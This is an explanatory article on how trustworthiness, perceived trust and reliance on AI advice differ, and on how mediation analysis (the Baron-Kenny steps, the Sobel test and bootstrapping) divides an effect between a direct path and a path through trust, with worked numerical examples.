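# Trustworthiness, perceived trust and reliance on AI advice: what mediation analysis can and cannot show

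## What are trustworthiness, perceived trust and reliance?

Many people now get advice from an AI system but make the final decision themselves. A radiologist reads a scan alongside a classifier's suggestion, and a loan officer sees a prediction of default before deciding whether to approve a loan. Researchers study when people follow such advice and whether they follow it when they should.

Trustworthiness is how far a person would be right to rely on an AI system for a given task. Experiments usually use the system's actual accuracy as a proxy for it. Perceived trust is the trust a person reports in the system, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice, adopting its answer or handing the task over to it entirely.

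A more trustworthy AI system may lead people to rely on it more by raising their trust in it, but it may also do so in ways that don't show up in the trust they report. Mediation analysis is a family of statistical methods for dividing the effect of a cause into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the effect of trustworthiness on reliance runs through perceived trust. The estimate means little unless the three variables are distinct, and everyday speech blurs them. "She trusts the tool" can mean that she thinks it is accurate, that she feels comfortable with it, or that she uses it.

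### Trust between judgement and action

These distinctions predate AI advisers. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposes a model of why one person at work trusts another. In this model, a person judges the other party's ability (skill in the domain that matters), benevolence (goodwill towards the person judging) and integrity (adherence to principles that person accepts). These judgements make up perceived trustworthiness. They combine with the person's general propensity to trust to produce trust, defined as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust leads to risk taking, as when a supervisor lets an employee handle an important account.

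Willingness involves no risk until a person acts on it, so Mayer and colleagues want researchers to measure the act as actual behaviour and the willingness with a survey or similar method. A person weighs their trust against the risk they perceive in the situation and acts if the trust is greater, so the same level of trust can lead to opposite behaviour in two settings. The behaviour can also occur without trust. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal, and she therefore sees little risk.

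The model also has a feedback loop. After taking a risk, the person revises their judgement of the other party according to how the risk turned out, and this changes their trust at the next encounter. With an AI adviser, this can happen every time someone learns whether a piece of advice was right, so trust is both a cause of reliance and a later consequence of it.

In 2004, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* applied these ideas to machines, partly in response to accidents. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. Engineers call this kind of failure misuse. Some paper-mill operators instead rejected automated controllers that could have helped them, which engineers call disuse.

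Lee and See found that earlier writers had defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. To separate these, they used a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and reliance is the resulting behaviour. In Lee and See's often-repeated phrase, trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because reliance can also depend on the operator's workload, their confidence in their own skill, the time available and the effort of engaging the automation.

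These definitions differ slightly, in a way that matters later for measurement. The 1995 definition treats trust as willingness, which is close to an intention, while the 2004 definition treats it as an attitude, which comes before intention. A question such as "would you follow this adviser?" will probably predict behaviour better than a question about attitude, partly because it is so close to the behaviour it is meant to explain.

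Lee and See also adapted the grounds of trust to machines, as performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They defined calibration as how closely trust matches a system's capability, and resolution as how finely trust separates better systems from worse ones. Trust that exceeds what the system can do is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Someone with poor resolution may rate the better of two systems only slightly higher, so the change in their rating could mediate hardly any change in reliance.

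### How people judge a system from cues

These older models start with a person's perceptions and barely explain how those perceptions arise from the system itself. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which distinguishes actual trustworthiness, perceived trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as a reported accuracy figure, an explanation, the look of the interface, a company logo, a colleague's opinion or a visible mistake.

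The accuracy of the inference depends partly on the system, which must provide relevant cues, meaning cues that vary with real trustworthiness. Performance on the task is a relevant cue. Brand popularity is a weak one, and a human-like manner may be worthless, since a designer can give it to any system, whatever its abilities. The cues must also be available, and users seldom have access to the training data, for example. Accuracy also depends on the person, who has to detect the cues and weigh them sensibly. People can miss a fact behind an inconspicuous link. Lay people tend to give a handful of their own experiences more weight than the results of large-scale testing, and users may give an error at the start of an interaction more weight than the same error later.

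A person can use the available cues correctly and still misjudge a system. If the system has a fault that none of those cues indicate, the person's judgement is justified but inaccurate, and it would be unfair to blame them for poor calibration.

The model uses thresholds to explain how perceived trustworthiness leads to trust and then to trusting behaviour. A person sees some evidence that the system meets their requirements, some evidence that it does not, and is uncertain about the rest. Trust begins once the favourable evidence passes a threshold, which is lower for people with a high propensity to trust. Trusting behaviour has its own threshold, which rises with the perceived risks and falls with the expected benefits. Schlicker and colleagues propose this as an initial idea in a conceptual paper that reports no experiment. The model is useful because it shows that many things besides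 trust can affect whether a person follows advice.

In the model, unlike in common usage, a system's actual trustworthiness is relative to a person's own standards. An accuracy of 85% may be enough for a novice who would do worse alone, while an expert might reasonably demand 95%. Strictly speaking, then, an experimenter who varies accuracy is varying a characteristic of the system, and how this changes its trustworthiness depends on what each user needs. When all the participants do the same task with similar skill, accuracy is an adequate proxy for trustworthiness.

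### How the three come apart

Trustworthiness, perceived trust and reliance can each change without the others changing. If a virus mutates, a system for detecting it can become less accurate, but users will trust and use it as before until they see a sign of the change. Giving an AI adviser a warmer manner can increase the trust people report without making the adviser more accurate, and if the stakes are high enough, they will still do the work themselves. When a deadline is near, people may accept more of the advice without trusting it more.

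Personality can have the same effect as the deadline. *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (Alarcon and Capiola, November 2025) proposes that some individual differences affect behaviour directly. One example is complacency potential, a general tendency to avoid effortful thinking. People with a strong tendency of this kind may not monitor a system, whatever they think of it.

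Experiments support this distinction. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 on a 7-point scale but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants got no feedback on their answers, their reliance did not vary with the assistant's quality. Their ratings still partly did, so some participants followed an assistant they had recognized as bad.

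*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found the same pattern in interviews with students, who had little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily. The reverse was true of human experts, whom the students trusted highly but seldom consulted. They rated the experts higher on knowledge and the AI higher on social ease. A plausible explanation is that the students' reasons for trusting a source differed from their reasons for using it, though people's accounts of their habits are weaker evidence than a record of the habits themselves.

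Trust and reliance are still related. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who reported more trust in the AI also followed its verdicts more often, with a correlation of .425. Less trusting participants used the underlying evidence more, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This correlation is compatible with trust influencing reliance, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often participants agreed with the advice.

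### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Its serious flaw is that it can rise with the system's accuracy even when the person ignores the advice. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions without looking at the advice and gets 70% of them right. If the system is right 60% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the two will agree on 54% of cases, with both right on 42% and both wrong on 12%. If the system is instead right 90% of the time, they will agree on 66%.

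The switch rate avoids this. It is the share of cases in which the person changed to the AI's answer, out of those in which they first disagreed with it. For the person who never looks at the advice, it is zero with both advisers. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) therefore treats switching as the stricter of the two measures, though the paper calls both measures of trust when they are measures of behaviour.

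The switch rate also shouldn't be read as trust because it can depend on how good the advice is. In the example above, the weaker adviser is right in only 39% of the disagreements and the stronger one in 79%. Anyone who can sometimes recognise a good answer on seeing it will switch more often with the stronger adviser, even if they trust both equally. Switching also depends on what people know about the particular case. Participants in *Why not both?* (2023) predicted whether someone's income was above or below a cut-off, with a model's help. When they were unsure and the model's confidence was high, those who saw only its confidence in the single case switched 60% of the time, while those who also learned that the model was right in 91% of its "less than 100K" predictions switched 89% of the time.

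Delegation is another kind of reliance, in which a person hands over a case or a whole task without reviewing each answer. It is the classic form in research on automation, where an operator chooses whether to engage the autopilot. Alarcon and Capiola distinguish compliance, which means acting when the system gives a cue, from reliance, which means refraining from action when it gives none. By these definitions, most studies of AI advice measure compliance, although the field calls it reliance.

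None of these rates distinguishes good advice from bad. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Even these plain definitions hide a difficulty. If a person and an AI make the same mistake independently, the usual scoring counts the case as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed looking only at disagreements in which one side is right:

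| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the advice, out of those where their initial answer was wrong and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which they keep their initial answer, out of those where it was right and the advice was wrong. Suppose someone starts out wrong in 20 cases where the advice is right and switches in 12 of them, and starts out right in 10 cases where the advice is wrong and holds firm in 7. Their relative AI reliance is 60% and their relative self-reliance is 70%. Their switch rate is 50% (15 of 30 cases), which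 doesn't show how well they chose.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are worth reporting together because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance, as people followed both good and bad advice more often. A single score can hide this, because when most of the advice is right, people can score higher by following more of it without getting better at judging it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for example, written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by a few percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, so there was no clear evidence that they helped people tell the two apart.

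Most of these measures require people to give an answer before they see the advice. In a concurrent design, people see the case and the advice together. Much ordinary software works this way, but the researcher never learns what each person would have decided alone, and so cannot compute a switch rate. In a sequential design, people decide first, then see the advice and may revise their answer. This gives the researcher a baseline for every case, but it is somewhat less realistic, because people who have already committed to an answer may treat advice differently from those who see it straight away.

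Most studies of appropriate reliance now use sequential designs, in which people decide first and then see the AI's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this design and four showed the advice at once, with some doing both. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Ten measured relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight agreement rates and eight switch rates. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The review excluded studies that recorded only agreement, switching or accuracy, so measurement across the whole field is probably cruder than these counts suggest. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, and that researchers have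 not yet agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

### Three boxes and an imagined experiment

A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect. In the basic mediation diagram, one arrow runs from the system to perceived trust, which is the mediator, and another from perceived trust to reliance. A third arrow runs directly from the system to reliance. The total effect is the whole change in reliance that a change in the system produces. The indirect effect is the part that goes through perceived trust, and the direct effect is the rest. Researchers usually estimate the indirect and direct effects with regression equations.

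The mediation model has no separate variable for perceived trustworthiness. If someone judges an adviser to be accurate and follows its advice for that reason, but gives it the same trust rating as before, the change in behaviour counts as a direct effect. "Direct" therefore means only that the effect did not pass through trust as the researcher measured it.

In an imagined experiment, participants judge a series of yes-or-no cases with an AI adviser. A computer randomly assigns each participant an adviser that is right either 60% or 90% of the time, and nobody tells them which they have. In the first set of cases, they learn the correct answer after each one, so the adviser's record is a cue they can detect. They then rate their trust in the adviser from 0 to 10. Finally, they judge further cases with the same adviser, each time giving their own answer, seeing the advice, and then giving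 a final answer.

The system box is the adviser's accuracy, the trust box is the rating, and the reliance box is the switch rate on the further cases. People give the rating before those cases because their experience of following the advice would otherwise affect it. The total effect is the difference in average switch rate between the two groups.

Two participants with the 90% adviser might have the same switch rate for different reasons. One has come to trust the adviser, rates it 8, and follows most of its recommendations. The other rates it 5, the same rating she would have given the weaker adviser, but she checks each recommendation against the case and usually finds that it is right.

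## Why must the direct path and the path through trust be separated?

Suppose the makers of the 90% adviser make it sound more confident without changing its accuracy. The participant who follows it out of trust may now rate it 9 instead of 8 and accept more of its recommendations, including wrong ones. The participant who checks each recommendation against the case has no reason to change what she does. Both had the same switch rate before the redesign, so the makers could not have predicted from behaviour alone whom the change would affect.

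The same goes for whole groups of users. Say two companies each upgrade an adviser, and both upgrades raise the switch rate from 0.40 to 0.60. At one company, the whole increase runs through trust. Anything that raises trust, such as a reassuring tone or a famous brand, will then raise reliance too, even if it doesn't improve the advice. Bad publicity would lower reliance, and people would turn down good advice. At the other company, the whole increase is direct, so a campaign to build trust would change the trust ratings but have little effect on reliance. To change how much people rely on that adviser, the company would have to change the advice itself or the conditions in which people use it.

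The difference also matters when an adviser becomes less accurate without users noticing. If an update cut its accuracy from 90% to 70%, users who judge each recommendation would immediately start rejecting more of them, even without knowing that anything had changed. Users who go by their trust in the adviser would keep following its advice as before until they had seen enough mistakes to trust it less.

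Trust would still matter even if the path from trust to reliance were weak. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, points out that an operator who has to depend on a system she distrusts may feel more stress and watch it more closely, and so do worse at her other tasks.

### Paths that cancel

A total effect is most misleading when the two paths have opposite effects. Suppose an adviser that never expressed doubt is updated to admit when it is unsure. The admissions help people see which recommendations are solid, which raises the switch rate by 0.10 at any given level of trust. They also make the adviser look less capable, so trust ratings drop by one point on the scale from 0 to 10. If each point of trust raises the switch rate by 0.10, the path through trust lowers the rate by 0.10, and the total effect is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.

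A researcher who compared only the switch rates would conclude that admitting uncertainty makes no difference to reliance. Many guides to mediation have told researchers to look for a mediator only after finding a total effect, so anyone following them would stop here. The designers would also miss that the switch rate would rise by 0.10 if they could keep the admissions and prevent the loss of trust, perhaps by showing users the adviser's record.

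In practice, the direct and indirect effects may not cancel out. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), earlier research found that hedged wording lowered users' confidence and made them accept fewer answers, with no gain in accuracy. If hedging also had a direct effect that raised acceptance, that effect was too small to offset the drop.

Opposing paths can also arise when a task gets harder. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, reason that people want more help with a hard problem and so rely on an automated aid more. But the aid makes more mistakes on hard problems, and people who notice the mistakes will trust it less and rely on it less.

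In the second of Pharmer and colleagues' two experiments, 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with an aid that recommended which way to turn. Its advice to turn was never wrong on easy problems, but it was wrong 27% of the time on moderate ones and 41% of the time on difficult ones. The students followed 81% of this advice on easy problems, 73% on moderate ones and 64% on difficult ones. Pharmer and colleagues had predicted that students would follow the advice more as the problems got harder, and they inferred that the loss of trust had outweighed the need for help. However, they asked about trust only once, at the end, and about the aid as a whole. The path through trust is therefore their interpretation, because they did not measure whether trust fell as the problems got harder.

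### What the direct path contains

The direct path can contain several mechanisms. Much of it may be people judging each piece of advice on its merits. This could explain why participants in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) tended to switch more as an aid became more reliable and less as it deteriorated, though their trust ratings stayed level. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a related formal distinction between reliance, defined as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and the person's difficulty in telling one situation from another.

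People also learn rules about when to follow an adviser. Someone may discover that an adviser handles routine cases well and unusual ones badly, and follow it more on the routine ones, while giving it the same overall rating as before.

Workload also influences how much people depend on automation. Patton cites several studies in which people depended on it more as their tasks became harder, though a couple found the opposite. Workload may also weaken the influence of trust. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites evidence from Ku and colleagues that trust predicts dependence less well when workload is high.

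Research from the 1990s suggested that people use automation less when their confidence in doing the task by hand exceeds their trust in the machine. Patton found the same pattern in a simulated warehouse, where people with higher trust and lower self-confidence used the automation more.

Sometimes people have no alternative to AI. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* reports interviews with eight computer science graduate students who relied on AI they did not trust. One called AI "terrible at math" but also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Another trusted the teaching assistants' knowledge but didn't want to bother them. Others feared looking incompetent and liked being able to ask an AI in private. Eight interviews can't show how common these reasons are, but if students use AI because it is available and private, making it more accurate or better at explaining itself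 may change their trust without changing how much they use it.

Workload, self-confidence and the lack of an alternative contribute to the direct effect only if the change in the system alters them. At 2 a.m. the AI is the student's only option whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time, so her lack of alternatives raises her reliance on both versions and needn't contribute to the difference between them. But a more accurate adviser might lower people's self-confidence by correcting them often, and they might then follow it more without rating it higher. That increase in reliance would be part of the direct effect. Influences that are the same for both versions can still weaken the relationship between trust and reliance, because they lead people to follow advice whatever they think of the adviser.

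### When the direct effect is only arithmetic

Part of a direct effect may involve no influence at all if the researcher measures reliance by the agreement rate, which can rise with the adviser's accuracy even when people ignore the advice. For yes-or-no cases and independent errors, if *h* is the accuracy of a person who ignores the advice and *a* is the adviser's:

agreement = *h* × *a* + (1 − *h*) × (1 − *a*)

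Each extra percentage point of adviser accuracy adds 2*h* − 1 points of agreement. When *h* is 0.7, that is 0.4 of a point, so a rise of 30 points in the adviser's accuracy adds 12 points of agreement. Above 50%, the better people are at the task, the larger the artefact becomes:

| Person's own accuracy | Agreement with 60% adviser | Agreement with 90% adviser | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
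| 70% | 54% | 66% | 12 points |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 24 points |

A mediation analysis would normally count these increases as a direct effect, because trust doesn't cause them. But it could count some of the artefact in the path through trust. Among people with the 90% adviser, those who are more skilled agree with it more often. If people judge an adviser partly by how often it agrees with them, more skilled people will also rate it higher, and trust will appear to cause agreement that would have occurred anyway.

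The ship experiment is open to the same objection. The students saw the aid's advice before they chose a turn, so nobody knows what they would have chosen alone. On easy problems, the aid's advice to turn was always correct, and students would often have picked the correct turn unaided, so their choices would often have matched the advice anyway. On difficult problems, the aid made more mistakes, and the students probably would have too. Some of the fall from 81% to 64% could therefore have occurred even if the students had ignored the aid.

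Researchers can avoid the artefact with a sequential design, which records people's first answers. When people see the advice from the start, researchers can instead use the answers of a control group that works without AI. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes how to calculate, for each case, the proportion by which disagreement with the AI is lower among people who see the advice than in the control group. If 40% of the control group and 30% of the advised group disagree with the AI on a case, the advice has removed a quarter of the disagreement.

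### How closely trust and reliance move together

If trust strongly influenced reliance, we would expect people who trust automation more to rely on it more. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the evidence in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people between trust and reliance, which they call "dependence", was low. A review in Patton's dissertation lists 25 such correlations from studies published between 1992 and 2022. They range from −.23 to .71 and average about .15, so trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in reliance.

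That average is a rough guide. The lowest correlation comes from an experiment with 18 participants and the highest from one with six. The studies also counted different things as dependence, from turning a machine on to agreeing with its alerts. Patton left out many papers because they did not report the necessary numbers.

Some later studies of decision aids, such as *Show me the evidence*, found closer relationships. Pharmer and colleagues found correlations of .45 in their first experiment and .59 and .67 in the two groups of their second. But their students rated the aid after a whole session of following or rejecting its advice, so the behaviour may have shaped the ratings. A correlation across people also doesn't show what happens when one person's trust changes.

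Patton and Wickens separately examined experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. Short cites three experiments for this result, so the ratio is probably imprecise. Pharmer and colleagues take it as a sign that different things influence trust and dependence. That may be true, but the ratio alone doesn't establish it, because the entire effect could pass through trust if a given rise in trust produced a rise in dependence half as large.

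How much of the effect trust could carry depends on how strongly dependence responds to trust. Suppose better automation raises trust by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread) and dependence by half of one. If one standard deviation of trust adds 0.15 of a standard deviation of dependence, in line with Patton's average, trust carries 0.15 of the 0.50, or 30% of the effect. If it adds 0.45, in line with the ship task's first experiment, trust carries 90%. Both calculations make the strong assumption that the correlation comes entirely from trust influencing dependence.

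### Is trust in AI anything more than reliance?

Some philosophers argue that what people call trust in AI is merely reliance, which would seem to leave no separate path through trust to measure. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument. On this view, genuine trust means counting on another's goodwill or sense of obligation. An AI system has no such motives, so people can rely on it as they rely on a chair, but they can't trust it.

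Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI as something they can trust even if the philosophers are right about what trust requires. They cite a study in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

For mediation analysis, what the attitude is called matters less than whether people have one that researchers can measure separately from behaviour. Someone who accepts the philosophers' argument could call the trust rating "expected reliability" and still ask how much of the effect runs through it. There would be no mediator only if people had no attitude towards the system apart from using it, and the evidence is against that. In another study that Everett and colleagues describe, people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements to a similar extent after advice from either.

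Many experimenters merge trust with reliance for a more practical reason, because they use behaviour to measure trust. Raees and Papangelis say researchers commonly call such behaviour "demonstrated trust", and *How Can I Trust You?* notes that reliance is sometimes called "trust behavior". In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones with a model's help, and the researchers defined trust as the percentage of cases in which people relied on the model's prediction. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, compare this with a study by Cheng and colleagues, who measured trust with a questionnaire. Lai and Tan reported that explanations increased trust, while Cheng and colleagues reported that they did not affect it. These findings need not conflict, since Lai and Tan measured reliance rather than the trust people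 reported.

Measuring trust through behaviour has some merit, because behaviour leaves a continuous record, while questionnaires interrupt the task and miss whatever happens between ratings. But if the switch rate measures both trust and reliance, the mediator and the outcome are the same variable. The whole effect then passes through trust by definition, and no experiment could reveal a direct effect.

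A researcher could avoid this by using a different behaviour to measure trust. Patton suggests tracking how much people look at the automation, since those who trust it more tend to look at it less. The average correlation between trust and looking was −.31, stronger than the one between trust and dependence. But that average comes from only three results, and trust explains only about 10% of the variation in looking, so looking is a poor substitute for asking people about their trust.

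Measuring both trust and reliance with questionnaires causes the reverse problem. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) asked 285 American adults to evaluate financial advice for people in imaginary situations. Participants said whether, in those people's place, they would trust the advice and feel comfortable following it. Trust was the strongest correlate of intended reliance, with a standardized coefficient of .594, and a model that also included their other judgements of the advice explained 83% of the variation in intended reliance. But nobody had to act on the advice. Two answers about the same imaginary decision are likely to be much more closely correlated than a trust rating and a real choice, so this design can make the path through trust look much stronger than it is.

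## How does mediation analysis divide an effect into two paths?

Researchers usually estimate the two paths by fitting two regressions to data from the same participants. A regression predicts one variable from others. It gives each predictor a coefficient, which is the amount the prediction changes when that predictor rises by one unit and the others stay the same. For the imagined experiment with the 60% and 90% advisers, the equations are:

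trust = *i*₁ + *a* × condition + error

switch rate = *i*₂ + *c′* × condition + *b* × trust + error

"Condition" is 0 for people with the 60% adviser and 1 for people with the 90% adviser. The constants *i*₁ and *i*₂ set the starting levels, and the errors cover other differences between people. The coefficient *a* is the difference in average trust between the two groups. The coefficient *b* is the extra switching associated with one more point of trust among people with the same adviser. The direct effect, *c′* (read "c prime"), is the difference in switching between people who report the same trust but have different advisers. The indirect effect is *a* × *b*.

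Suppose average trust is 5 with the weaker adviser and 7 with the stronger one, so *a* = 2. Each point of trust adds 0.04 to the switch rate, so *b* = 0.04 and the indirect effect is 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The direct effect is 0.12. With *i*₂ at 0.20, the second equation gives these predictions:

| Adviser | Trust | Calculation | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 0.20 + 0.04 × 5 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 5 | 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 × 5 | 0.52 |
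| 90% | 7 | 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 × 7 | 0.60 |

Changing the adviser while trust stays at 5 raises the switch rate by 0.12. Raising trust to 7 then adds 0.08, for a total effect of 0.20.

The researcher can observe the averages in the first and last rows, but the middle row is a prediction, because neither group combines the better adviser with the lower average trust. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) gives the lack of two observable conditions to compare as one reason why direct and indirect effects are harder to grasp than total effects. The accuracy of the 0.52 figure depends on the equation used to calculate it, and interpreting *b* as an effect of trust requires further assumptions, which random assignment of the adviser does not guarantee.

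### Why the two parts add up to the total

A third regression leaves trust out and gives the total effect, *c*:

switch rate = *i*₃ + *c* × condition + error

Putting the equation for trust into the equation for the switch rate gives:

switch rate = (*i*₂ + *b* × *i*₁) + (*c′* + *a* × *b*) × condition + error

The number multiplying "condition" must be the same in both, so *c* = *c′* + *ab*. This holds exactly in the data if the researcher fits all three equations to the same people by ordinary least squares, the usual method for linear regression. Multiplying *a* by *b* then gives the same indirect effect as subtracting *c′* from *c*.

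*The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 79 medical and nursing students wrote one piece with an AI agent and a second without it. The researchers estimated how strongly students' knowledge of generative AI predicted their unaided writing, and how much of that effect was mediated by their performance with the agent. Among students whose agent waited for questions, the total effect of 0.172 split into a direct effect of 0.140 and an indirect effect of 0.032. Among those whose agent took the initiative, the total was 0.029, with a direct effect of 0.007 and an indirect effect of 0.022.

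The second equation assumes that a point of trust adds the same amount to the switch rate with both advisers. If it doesn't, there is more than one correct way to divide the total. Suppose a point of trust adds 0.02 with the weaker adviser and 0.05 with the stronger one. The two-point rise in trust then adds 0.04 with the weaker adviser or 0.10 with the stronger one, so the direct effect is 0.16 or 0.10. In *Mediation Analysis*, MacKinnon, Fairchild and Fritz (2007) advise researchers to test routinely for this kind of interaction.

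### From Baron and Kenny's steps to the bootstrap

Estimates vary by chance, so researchers need a way to decide whether an indirect effect is more than noise. Suppose the imagined experiment has 64 participants and produces the results below. The standard error is roughly how far an estimate would vary from one sample to the next. An effect is statistically significant here if its 95% interval excludes zero.

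| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* (adviser to trust) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.02 to 2.98 |
| *b* (trust to switching) | 0.04 | 0.018 | 0.005 to 0.075 |
| *c′* (direct effect) | 0.12 | 0.08 | −0.04 to 0.28 |
| *c* (total effect) | 0.20 | 0.075 | 0.05 to 0.35 |

For decades most psychologists followed a procedure from Baron and Kenny (1986), in *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research*. Its usual form has four steps, and the imagined experiment passes all of them. The researcher checks that the adviser affects switching (*c*), that the adviser affects trust (*a*), that trust predicts switching among people with the same adviser (*b*), and that the adviser's effect on switching shrinks once trust is in the equation.

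The steps were useful because they made researchers look at each link in the chain. But they never test the indirect effect itself, so someone who has completed them still doesn't know how precise the estimate of 0.08 is. A more serious fault is that the first step requires a significant total effect, and an indirect effect can exist without one. This can happen when the two paths work in opposite directions, as with the adviser whose admissions of doubt made its advice easier to judge but lowered trust.

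It can also happen when both paths point the same way, because the total effect may be harder to detect than the links that make up the indirect effect. If there is no direct effect and *a* and *b* are each a tenth of a standard deviation, the total effect is only a hundredth. For small values of *a* and *b*, MacKinnon and colleagues cite an estimate that the four steps need about 21,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting mediation.

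In *Mediation Analysis in Social Psychology* (2011), Rucker, Preacher and colleagues simulated thousands of studies in which *a* and *b* were both 0.4 and the total effect was 0.2. With 50 people per study, 48% of the studies that found no significant total effect found a significant indirect effect. When the total effect was 0.4, the figure was 11%. They recommend dropping the first step, which requires a significant total effect, but say that a theory that predicts a total effect still needs evidence of one. An indirect effect alone therefore can't support a company's claim that its more accurate adviser increases reliance.

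The Sobel test, from 1982, tests the product *ab* directly. Its standard error combines the uncertainty in both links:

standard error of *ab* = √(*b*² × *s*ₐ² + *a*² × *s*_b²)

Here *s*ₐ and *s*_b are the standard errors of *a* and *b*. Baron and Kenny included the test in their article and noted that its formula leaves out a term, *s*ₐ² × *s*_b², which is usually small. In the imagined experiment, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.0004 + 0.0013), or about 0.041. The indirect effect of 0.08 is therefore 1.94 standard errors from zero, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance, and its 95% interval runs from −0.001 to 0.161. So the indirect effect is not significant by the Sobel test, although both links that make it up are significant.

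The product of two normally distributed estimates is usually skewed, but the Sobel test treats estimates of *ab* as if they followed a symmetrical bell curve. When the indirect effect is positive, the long tail is on the high side, so the Sobel interval sits too low. In the simulations that MacKinnon and colleagues describe, the Sobel test and the four steps both missed many real effects. Requiring only that *a* and *b* each be significant did better.

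Bootstrapping uses the data to estimate how much *ab* varies, without assuming a bell curve. The computer draws 64 participants at random from the 64 in the study, putting each one back before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It fits both regressions to this new sample and multiplies *a* by *b*. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the products form the interval. For the imagined experiment, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.17, which excludes zero and extends further above 0.08 than below it.

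In 2004 Preacher and Hayes published macros that did this automatically in common statistics packages, and the bootstrap is now the usual test. *Career awareness as a mediator between communication skills and entrepreneurial tendencies*, a 2026 study of future sport managers, still reports the four steps so that readers can compare it with older work, but bases its conclusion on the bootstrap interval.

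*Permutation-based methods for mediation analysis in studies with small sample sizes* compared three versions of the bootstrap in four difficult simulated cases with no true indirect effect. Taking the middle 95%, as above, kept the rate of false alarms closest to the intended level. Two "bias-corrected" versions gave too many false alarms in all four cases, although they were better at detecting real effects. All versions show only how precisely the study has estimated *ab*, not whether trust causes reliance.

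### "Full" and "partial" mediation

Researchers often report that a mediator "fully" or "partially" explains an effect. By convention, mediation is full if the indirect effect is significant and the direct effect isn't, and partial if both are significant.

By this convention, the imagined experiment shows full mediation, because the interval for the direct effect, −0.04 to 0.28, includes zero. But the best estimate of the direct effect is 0.12, which is 50% larger than the indirect effect, and the interval also includes values more than three times the indirect effect. A non-significant result means that the study could not distinguish the direct effect from zero, which is likely in a small study even if the effect exists. With 256 participants and the same estimates, the standard error would halve, the interval would run from 0.04 to 0.20, and the researcher would report partial mediation.

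In a second simulation, Rucker and colleagues found that findings of full mediation became rarer as samples grew, although the true effects stayed the same. A researcher is therefore most likely to find full mediation with a sample just large enough to detect the total effect.

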